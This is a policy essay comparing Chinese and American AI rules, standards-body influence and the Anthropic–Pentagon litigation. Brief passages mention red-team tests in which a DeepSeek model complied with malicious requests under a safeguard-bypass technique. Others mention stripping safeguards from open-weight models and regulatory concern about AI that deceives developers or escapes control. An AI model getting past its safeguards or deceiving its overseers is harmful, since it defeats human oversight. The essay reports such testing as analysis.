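A consistent critic of unchecked power should also object to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whose ratings are close to China's. The United States has treated them very differently than China. In May 2025 the Trump administration and the Emirates announced plans for one of the world's largest AI data centre campuses, in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI joined the project. Later that year Anthropic accepted money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, although V-Dem gives Qatar only 0.09 for liberal democracy.

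Defenders can answer that the danger depends on power as well as on the lack of checks. The Gulf states depend on American chips and have no developer that rivals the leading American or Chinese ones, so they are less able to shape other countries' rules. This answer is fair, but it weakens with every large data centre built there. It also doesn't address the risk to people inside those countries, whose governments could use AI for surveillance just as China's does.

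The label "democracies" can hide these choices. In AI Frontiers, Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends working more closely with "like-minded partners such as India". India holds competitive elections, but Nord and colleagues class it as an autocracy. One can dispute that rating or think India is a useful partner anyway. But a coalition that includes India and the Gulf monarchies is a coalition of American partners, and its members' institutions don't guarantee that it will write liberal rules.

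### When American checks weaken

The same test applies to the United States. Its liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which V-Dem calls by far the largest one-year US drop since 1789. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly country ratings show a larger fall. The biggest declines were in oversight of the president, the rule of law, and freedom of expression. The Pew Research Center notes that V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president are at their lowest in over a century.

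These are expert judgements, and experts can overreact to a year of dramatic news. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025, and even the top of that range is well below the previous year's estimate. The score could also be too high, because V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years and carried the 2024 ratings forward. Even so, the United States remains much closer to Taiwan than to China on both indices.

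A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since tested those checks. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation allowed the government to forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

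Anthropic sued in California and in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation within weeks. According to DW, she thought the government was free to stop using Claude but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public. In August the California court ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority did not require hostile intent, because the law at issue covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case concerns an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges found the Pentagon had skipped mandatory procedures but treated this as a harmless error. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because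 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the court resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour on national security grounds.

In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials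 Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

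The Pentagon's position has some merit. Soldiers could die if a model refused to work during an operation, and elected officials arguably have a better claim than a company to decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Anthropic's own paper on China says that responsibility for the rules of AI should rest with democratically elected governments. But the government can refuse to buy a product, so it doesn't need the power to stop other companies from using that product in their work for the military. The California court found that the government had used that power to punish speech.

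Unlike Ant Group, Anthropic could sue its government, win one case and keep arguing in public. This is a large difference between the two systems. But American judges defer most to the government on national security, which is also where the most dangerous uses of AI are likely to be. An American lead would therefore protect less against military or intelligence abuses than the country's overall rating suggests.

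The claim also applies to companies. If AI becomes as powerful as Anthropic expects, a few unelected executives will decide what the strongest models may do. Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance may have protected Americans, but another company could use the same freedom less well. Anyone who objects to the Chinese government's unchecked power therefore has a reason to want regulators and outside inspectors for American AI companies.

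### From a party to a people

American officials have not always limited their objections to China's institutions. In April 2019 Kiron Skinner, then the State Department's director of policy planning, described the competition with China as a fight with "a really different civilization" and a different ideology. She added that China was the first great-power competitor of the United States that was "not Caucasian". This overlooked Japan, which the United States fought in the Second World War. Japan is now a democracy and one of America's closest allies, though its population and much of its culture stayed the same when its government changed.

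Milder versions still occur. Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator quoted in AI Frontiers, said that China would "program the AI with Chinese values". Chinese regulations require AI systems to reflect the party's "core socialist values", which Chinese citizens can't vote on. Drexel himself distinguishes the party from the Chinese people, though he also writes of "civilizational escape velocity". He also points out that American companies were indispensable in building China's system of digital control, which doesn't fit the idea that such systems grow out of Chinese culture.

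The Justice Department's China Initiative had more serious consequences. It began in November 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft, but prosecutors also used it against academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases by late 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted.

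Neither figure proves bias. Chinese intelligence services often recruit Chinese nationals, so even an unbiased campaign against them would charge many Chinese people. Many defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, which lowers the conviction rate. The campaign also had some clear successes, including the conviction of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology.

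The cases against academics are more troubling. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a trial in which an FBI agent admitted using false information about him. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying about his Chinese funding. When the department ended the campaign in February 2022, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but he accepted that the campaign had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

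Many scientists shared that perception. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the campaign ended, and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even much lower shares would weaken the leadership argument, which depends on talented researchers moving to the United States and staying there.

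The campaign can't fully explain the separation between the two countries' scientists. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares the numbers of joint papers and citations with those expected from each country's total output. By that measure, the United States and China have been drifting apart since the 2000s, well before 2018, although the absolute number of joint papers has grown.

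Critics of the leadership argument say that talk of an AI race encourages this kind of suspicion. If the rival state can call on any of its citizens, each of them looks like a possible agent, and officials who fear losing the race have little patience for judging people case by case. Ding also objects to the moral framing and compares Anthropic's two scenarios to a fanatic's division of the world into good and evil. Beijing is partly responsible. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, argues that other countries responded to Article 7 by scrutinising Chinese citizens and companies in general.

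Those who make the institutional argument can reply that its abuse doesn't refute it. The party's power over Chinese developers is the same whether or not an American prosecutor treats Gang Chen unfairly. But the argument supports checks on who funds a researcher, who employs them and what systems they can reach, not checks based on ancestry. The China Initiative shows that a neutral rule isn't enough to prevent ancestry from influencing who gets checked. The duty to disclose foreign ties applied to every scientist with a federal grant, so much depended on whose disclosures investigators chose to examine.

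## How different are the rules that China and the United States want?

The leadership argument assumes that a party-state and a democracy write different rules for AI. Both countries now have enough AI rules to test this assumption. The rules differ sharply on political speech and on which government demands a company may refuse. On weapons, fraud and AI that escapes human control, they overlap more than talk of rival systems suggests.

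### How a Chinese chatbot gets permission to launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people. These services must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures do not specify how to carry out the assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from China's national committee for cyber security standards, TC260, supplied the method. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, treats it as the benchmark for the assessment. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the requirements.

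The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight breaches of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the country's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health;
- five commercial offences, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
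- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate or useless, in sensitive services such as medicine.

Much of this would look ordinary in a Western company's usage policy. Only a few items in the first group are distinctly political, and these protect the state, its image and national unity.

A developer starts with its training data, sampling each source before collecting from it and dropping the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection. It may not train on information that China's cyber security rules block, and it must balance foreign data with domestic data. Then it filters the remaining data and checks the result by hand and with software.

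Next the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. Each political or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, and every other risk needs at least 20. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The developer then draws samples and scores the model.

| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
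|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

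The questions that the model should not refuse must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as health. The model has to answer most of these questions while avoiding the listed risks, so in practice the developer must train it to give acceptable accounts of Chinese politics rather than refuse to discuss the subject.

A model that falls short of the thresholds can sometimes pass by chance. One that refuses 93% of the forbidden questions overall would still reach 95% in about one in ten random samples of 300. The developer may also run the test itself.

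Finally, the developer submits a report with its filing. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report, so particular people answer for the results. A company that builds on somebody else's model may use only a model already on file with the regulator. Regulators can also test the service and delay its launch, so filing works much like licensing. They had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. After launch, the provider must monitor what users type. If a user enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, the provider must take measures such as suspending that user's service.

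The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned this document into a national standard, in force since November 2025. DeepSeek joined the drafters. The main text still requires the 90% pass rate, but most of the other numbers are now in an appendix of reference methods. The standard is formally a recommendation, though a company that needs the regulator's acceptance has good reason to follow it. The Georgetown University editors of the English translation find it unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

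The 2024 document also told developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological or chemical weapons, but set no tests for these. The main text of the 2025 standard dropped the clause. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, shows that the final text keeps closely to the same 31 risks, nearly all of them everyday harms.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model offered only abroad falls outside them. The filing regime is therefore good evidence of what the party wants at home, but weaker evidence of what it would ask of Brazil or Indonesia.

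### From content to control

China's concern with more extreme dangers appears mainly in other documents. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. According to China Daily, it added a principle of preventing loss of control and an appendix calling for ultimate human control over AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, noted new passages on lost jobs and on criminals who could use open-source models to train "malicious models". Carnegie welcomed the attention to misuse but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it involved little more than stronger assessment of security flaws.

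A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further. Its preface describes AI that has begun to improve itself and raises the question of whether the technology could develop beyond what humans can foresee and control. The framework also has a separate scheme for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean column, compares this scheme to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator revokes its credentials when taking it out of service.

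Some of these ideas are becoming requirements. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a May 2026 policy in which three Chinese agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by AI agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety.

Two further sets of Chinese rules deal with how AI affects ordinary users. Since September 2025, AI services have had to put visible labels on generated content and hidden ones in the file. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users what they find. The rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover companion chatbots. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the government still encourages companion services in principle, within defined limits.

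### The American mixture

No American federal law requires developers to test or register a chatbot before releasing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with their developers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing what the strongest models can do in cyber attacks, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

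The binding rules for frontier developers in the US come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The federal government doesn't fully support this approach, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy.

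The federal government also uses its purchasing power. Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers.

In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls that is not enforceable in court. The companies agreed to have an external auditor and a board committee for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

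### Political content and access for the state

Both governments have rules about politics in AI, and the American order is open to some of the same criticism as the Chinese standard. The order's term "ideological neutrality" is vague, and officials who dislike a model's answers could use it to punish the developer. CAISI also examines politics in foreign models. The administration's AI Action Plan called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow state narratives, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* explains.

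But the Chinese rules apply much more widely than the American ones. An American company whose model fails the neutrality test loses federal contracts but can still sell to everyone else, while a Chinese company whose model fails the political test can't legally offer it to the public. The First Amendment would probably stop Congress from copying the Chinese list, because most of what it forbids people to say about the state is protected speech in America. This conflict is real and follows directly from China's political system, since a ruling party that permits no organised opposition can't easily let a chatbot argue for one.

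The other real conflict is over the state's access to information about AI systems. Under the Interim Measures, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request and give them the technical and data support they need. The 2025 national standard requires AI that runs on a phone or other device to keep safety logs and allow their upload or export. Safety inspectors have legitimate uses for such records, and European regulators can also demand technical documents. But in China the state can also invoke the intelligence law, and companies have no independent court in which to challenge the police.

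American agencies also want access, as Section 702 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. But federal testing of new models remains voluntary, and a company can fight most other demands in court. Both governments want to know what the strongest models can do, so the conflict is mostly about a company's power to refuse.

### Shared worries in a different order

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently, according to Outlook India. The rules support his view in several areas.

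China and California have written similar rules for companion chatbots, evidently in response to similar tragedies. China's draft rules of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. California's SB 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors, and a procedure for handling suicidal users. California has also passed a law on hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, but it applies only to large providers.

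The rules on incident reporting overlap too. China's general rules on cyber security incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious one. TC260 has issued separate guidance on responding to AI emergencies, which AI Safety in China describes as a foundation for later work. China's deadline is much shorter than California's, but California's law covers some events that a cyber security rule might miss, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

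Both governments also fear what terrorists and criminals could do with AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) presents this fear as common ground for their talks. They fear each other's models in much the same terms. Anthropic worries about a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, and China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that Mythos, an American model, could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

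The rules differ in emphasis, starting with which systems they cover. California regulates the most powerful models because they might cause a catastrophe. China regulates any public service that might influence opinion, so a weak chatbot with many users gets more official attention there than a strong model inside a laboratory. According to OhmyNews, South Korea's AI law concentrates on where people use the technology, with special duties in ten fields such as health care and hiring.

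China also checks a service before launch, while American law relies more on disclosure, lawsuits and reports after something goes wrong. China's standard is stricter in some respects about what companies do with people's data. It requires developers to get consent before training on personal information and to let users opt out, within about four clicks, of having their conversations used for training. The United States has no general federal privacy law with these requirements.

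These differences match political systems less closely. The European Union's members are democracies, yet its AI Act imposes binding duties before some systems reach the market, which is closer to China's approach than to Washington's voluntary tests. South Korea and the United States are both democracies, but they chose to regulate different things. A country's political system seems to be a much better predictor of whether it will censor criticism of the government than of whether it will require a label, an audit or a test for dangerous abilities.

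### What developers test and what they publish

China and the United States can share worries about AI and still act differently. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic doesn't list the 13 developers or say what counts as a safety evaluation, so an outsider can't easily repeat the count. Counting models instead of companies could also give a different result, because a developer may publish tests for its newest model and none for the rest.

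The figure counts only published tests, and many tests in China stay private. Every developer that files a chatbot must assess it, but the report goes to the regulator rather than being published. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 Chinese models in 2025 and reported most of the results without naming the developers, according to a translation in ChinAI. Foreign governments and customers learn little from either process. But much of this testing concerns forbidden content, so the private tests probably don't include many on biological weapons.

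State laboratories are sometimes more open. Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI on a detailed procedure for monitoring and managing frontier risks and published test results alongside it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. China also has a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. But a separate Carnegie Endowment paper on the association (2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

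Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of Western ones. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) saw this as an opening for an agreement between the two countries' developers. China Daily reports that seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments through an industry alliance. But AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, a set of international safety promises from 2024, had fulfilled them, while compliance elsewhere was uneven.

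The products also differ. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST. In one CAISI test cited by Anthropic, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI is part of the US government, which calls these models "adversary AI", so independent replication would be useful, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

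CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, were more mixed. NIST reports that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and would help with software attacks. But it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can still remove its safeguards, whichever country the model comes from.

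The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, ranks companies rather than countries. In December 2025 it put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of a second group, which included xAI and Meta from the United States and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud from China. All the Chinese companies were in the lower group, so nationality matters, but American law had not brought xAI and Meta up to Anthropic's level.

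Even the leading companies' plans have serious gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that American developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. TC260-003 sets plenty of numerical thresholds for socialist values and discrimination, but none specifically for help with a biological weapon. Each country could therefore borrow from the other. China could add tests for catastrophic misuse to its existing filing process, and American regulators could require pass marks for the dangers that companies already say they care about.

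### Beijing's case for equal rights

Chinese officials reject the idea that the world must choose between American and Chinese rules. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It says that companies selling AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the buyer's country. It opposes ideological blocs and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral pressure to keep others from developing AI. It also supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the passage on these talks. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI.

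China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 repeats these principles and adds more practical proposals. It calls on countries to build digital infrastructure, share open-source technology and help poorer states train people and take part in writing standards. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, summarised the position in September 2026: "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026).

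This argument has force well beyond China. Kenyans and Indonesians cannot vote in American elections, so for them a foreign democracy's AI rules are still made by other people. American chip controls affect universities and hospitals as well as armies, and a poorer country may reasonably ask who will decide whether it gets the next generation of technology. According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI and includes a right not to be forced to take sides.

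Western critics answer that sovereign equality protects governments, which may not represent the people they govern. If every state may set its own rules on AI and expect foreign companies to obey them, the principle protects a dictator's censorship rules as much as a parliament's privacy rules. It gives Uyghurs in Xinjiang no say in how the police use facial recognition.

China also does not fully follow its own principles. Its requirement that public services be built only on filed models has helped keep American chatbots out of the country, although OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there either. By October 2026 China had its own AI export controls. Concordia AI, writing in *AI Safety in China* that month, did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models. China may say it is responding to American pressure, but the controls make it harder for China to argue that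 such restrictions are wrong in principle.

Other critics doubt that Beijing would keep a safety agreement. An analyst interviewed in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that China used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information, and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. He also thinks cooperation will eventually be necessary.

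Chinese negotiators have grounds for similar doubts. American AI policy shifted abruptly with the last change of president, and the White House accord depends on companies keeping their word. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither government has a mature system for combining technical tests, security concerns and political decisions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes Trump's June order as something concrete Washington can bring to the talks.

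Read literally, Beijing's principles would have each country write its own rules and leave China's alone, rather than adopt TC260-003. That would protect repression in China and give Beijing a reason to oppose any international rule that limits that repression, but it is different from trying to make the rest of the world live under Chinese rules.

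## How much influence has China gained in international standards bodies?

China now has a very large presence in international standards bodies, but it has had less success with proposals that other countries opposed. Its influence is greatest where Huawei's engineers do much of the work and at the ITU, where governments have the final vote and many Western companies no longer take part. Much of the Western fear about AI comes from telecommunications, where China has spent two decades trying to get other countries to use standards that Chinese companies helped write, although Chinese officials say every country should write its own rules for AI.

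### How the state organises the work

In the 2000s China tried to compete with international standards by writing its own. It promoted WAPI, an alternative to the security system in Wi-Fi, and a Chinese format for high-definition discs. Neither caught on abroad. Officials then began sending more Chinese experts to the international bodies, with instructions to submit proposals and compete for leading posts, according to Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022). NIST commissioned the study from Exovera, a defence contractor's subsidiary, at the request of Congress.

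The Standardization Administration of China represents the country at ISO and IEC, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does so at the ITU. Company engineers reportedly do much of the drafting of domestic standards, and Chinese law has recognised standards written by industry associations since 2018. Teleanu calls this system "market-driven, government-led". The Dutch research institute Clingendael argues that the government brought in companies for their expertise, not to give up control.

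China also has about 870 domestic committees that mirror those of ISO and IEC. They read the international drafts, collect comments and settle how China will vote. This is legitimate, since each country has one vote at ISO and has to agree on a position. A common national position is a bigger problem in bodies such as 3GPP, where companies vote separately and are supposed to judge proposals for themselves.

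Chinese local governments subsidise work on international standards. In 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,700, to any organisation that helped to write one. By one American estimate, a company spends $300,000 a year on one engineer who drafts proposals and travels to meetings. The district's payment would cover little of that, but it could make a quick, weak proposal worth submitting. Other public money covers membership fees, travel and training, which can lead to better work.

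Officials also have bureaucratic reasons to value quantity. Exovera found that the Standardization Administration's reporting forms count the posts Chinese experts hold, the meetings they attend and the international standards they lead. The forms also count the Chinese standards that regional organisations and other countries' standards bodies use. Every measure Exovera lists is a number, so a minor standard counts as much as an important one.

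According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, "China Standards 2035" was a research project, begun in 2018, that recommended ways to improve how China writes standards. Its main recommendations would have given industry a stronger role within a state-guided system, but they caused intense infighting in the bureaucracy, and the government never fully adopted them. American commentators often cite the project as Beijing's master plan. *Countering China’s Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* (Schaefer and Pletka 2022), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes it as a plan for Chinese companies to set standards and collect the profits.

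In October 2021 the party and government instead issued a National Standardization Development Outline. Exovera considers it the culmination of the 2035 project, so accounts differ on how much of the project survived. The outline calls for 85% of Chinese standards to match international ones, a target that Sheehan and Feldgoise think unrealistic for the foreseeable future. China is trying to move towards it both by adopting foreign standards and by persuading international bodies to adopt Chinese ones. The outline confirms that Beijing wants more influence in the standards bodies, but neither it nor the project amounts to a timetable for taking them over.

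### Committees, posts and patents

China's participation has grown. The counts below come from Sheehan and Feldgoise, Exovera and Clingendael. The American figures are for the same date as the later Chinese ones.

| | China, earlier | China, later | United States, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees joined | 465 (2005) | 778 (March 2025) | 562 |
| ISO committee secretariats | 51 (2012) | 90 (March 2025) | 92 |
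| ISO working groups led | 75 (2012) | 226 (2021) | 421 |
| ITU members, including companies and universities | 16 (2012) | 106 (July 2022) | 118 |
| Share of contributions to ITU-T study groups | 29% (2012) | 53% (2021) | About 10% |

In 2021 China belonged to 668 ISO committees, third behind the United Kingdom and Germany. It held 69 secretariats, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. The country with the secretariat organises a committee's work and helps to set its agenda. By March 2025 China had joined more committees than any other country in Clingendael's comparison. Clingendael ranks it second for secretariats, but its own figures would put China third with 90, behind Germany with 134 and the United States with 92.

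These gains are large, but they don't give China control of ISO. In July 2022 it held 76 of 759 secretariats, or 10%, which was less than its share of the world's economic output (more than a sixth).

China's position at the ITU is much stronger. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese official, led the organisation from 2015 to 2022, when an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won the election to succeed him. Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 1,055 contributions to ITU-T's study groups in 2021, though contributions include comments and corrections as well as proposals for new standards.

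Between 2017 and 2021, Chinese experts led or helped to lead the work on 56 of ITU-T's 81 technical questions. These working-level posts attract little competition, and several people can share them. China did no better than other active countries in securing study group chairs, which are more competitive. It held two of 11 chairs in that period and only one in the next.

Figures on Chinese support for the ITU's work items, which are projects for new standards and reports, can also mislead. Exovera counted 2,766 work items between 2017 and 2022, of which 646 listed Chinese organisations as supporters. That is 65% of the items with any named supporter but only 23% of the total, because almost two-thirds of the items listed no supporter.

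China's influence in 5G rests more on technology than on posts in standards bodies. Schaefer and Pletka cite figures from the patent research firm IPlytics that credit Chinese companies with more than 40% of the patents and applications declared relevant to 5G, and with about 35% of contributions to 3GPP. American companies had slightly over 15% of the patents. But companies make these declarations themselves, and a declared patent may turn out not to be essential to the standard. Depending on the analyst's method, the company with the most essential patents may be Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia.

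Royalties give yet another ranking. ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), from a Washington think tank that favours technology companies, reports that Qualcomm could ask for as much as $16.25 per handset and Ericsson $5, while Huawei expected to charge $2.50. These asking prices come from different years and cover only handsets, but they suggest that the company with the most patents doesn't necessarily earn the most from them.

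### Why more proposals don't mean more power

An expert with one good proposal can have more influence than a company with fifty poor ones. Other participants told researchers that Chinese representatives sometimes submitted documents that addressed no real problem and contained little engineering. Some Chinese agencies encouraged contributors to split one submission into several. Many weak proposals can slow a committee down, but its members don't have to approve them.

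The 5G record is better than these complaints suggest. According to 2019 IPlytics data cited by ITIF, Huawei had made 19,473 contributions to 3GPP's work on 5G, of which 30% were approved. Ericsson had made 15,072, of which 34% were approved. Huawei made 29% more contributions but had only about 14% more approved. It was still the largest contributor by either measure, and a company can't get thousands of technical changes approved just by attending 3GPP meetings. ITIF notes that Huawei was also the largest maker of telecoms equipment, so one would expect it to do much of the work.

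Exovera also argues that China gains influence by starting early. When a technology is new, Chinese experts often offer to write the vocabulary, the overall architecture and the plan for future standards. Later authors build on these documents. In 2013 China proposed that the joint committee of ISO and IEC study "smart cities", which use sensors and software to run services such as traffic and lighting. Chinese experts led the study group, and after the committee created a permanent working group in 2015, they held every leading post in it up to Exovera's 2022 study.

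Chinese experts also wrote a basic architecture for the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices that exchange data, although they held no formal leadership post in the relevant ISO groups. A count of posts would miss this influence. ISO doesn't publish who wrote each standard, so Exovera pieced together the authorship from working-group pages and press reports. It is harder to tell how much China benefits. A shared vocabulary may help Chinese companies sell their products, but it doesn't oblige a city to buy them or to install cameras.

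Committee leaders have more direct power. Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* compares the rules for chairs at the ITU, 3GPP, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes the Wi-Fi standards, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that maintains the internet's core protocols. Chairs manage the discussion, decide whether there is consensus and are often the first to hear complaints that the rules were broken. Some can delay or stall a proposal. The chair's judgement of consensus matters especially at the IETF, which has no formal votes and holds most of its discussion by email.

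These bodies also limit their chairs' power. An ITU study group chair can serve at most two terms. 3GPP members elect chairs by secret ballot, and a group's chair and vice-chairs normally have to come from different regions and companies. If 30% of a group's members request it, the group votes on dismissing its chair. All four bodies expect chairs to put aside their employers' interests, but Baron and Kanevskaia concede that outsiders can hardly check whether they do.

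Western committee leaders have also been biased. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable because volunteers on its boiler committee used their positions against a competitor's product. In 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, Baron and Kanevskaia found that Chinese participants made up a smaller share of chairs than of meeting attendees. Western participants were still the majority.

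Huawei is the exception among Chinese companies. It sent more people to these bodies than any other company and, like large Western companies, held more chairs than its attendance alone would predict. Its share of chairs will probably grow, since experience in a body is the best predictor of who becomes chair.

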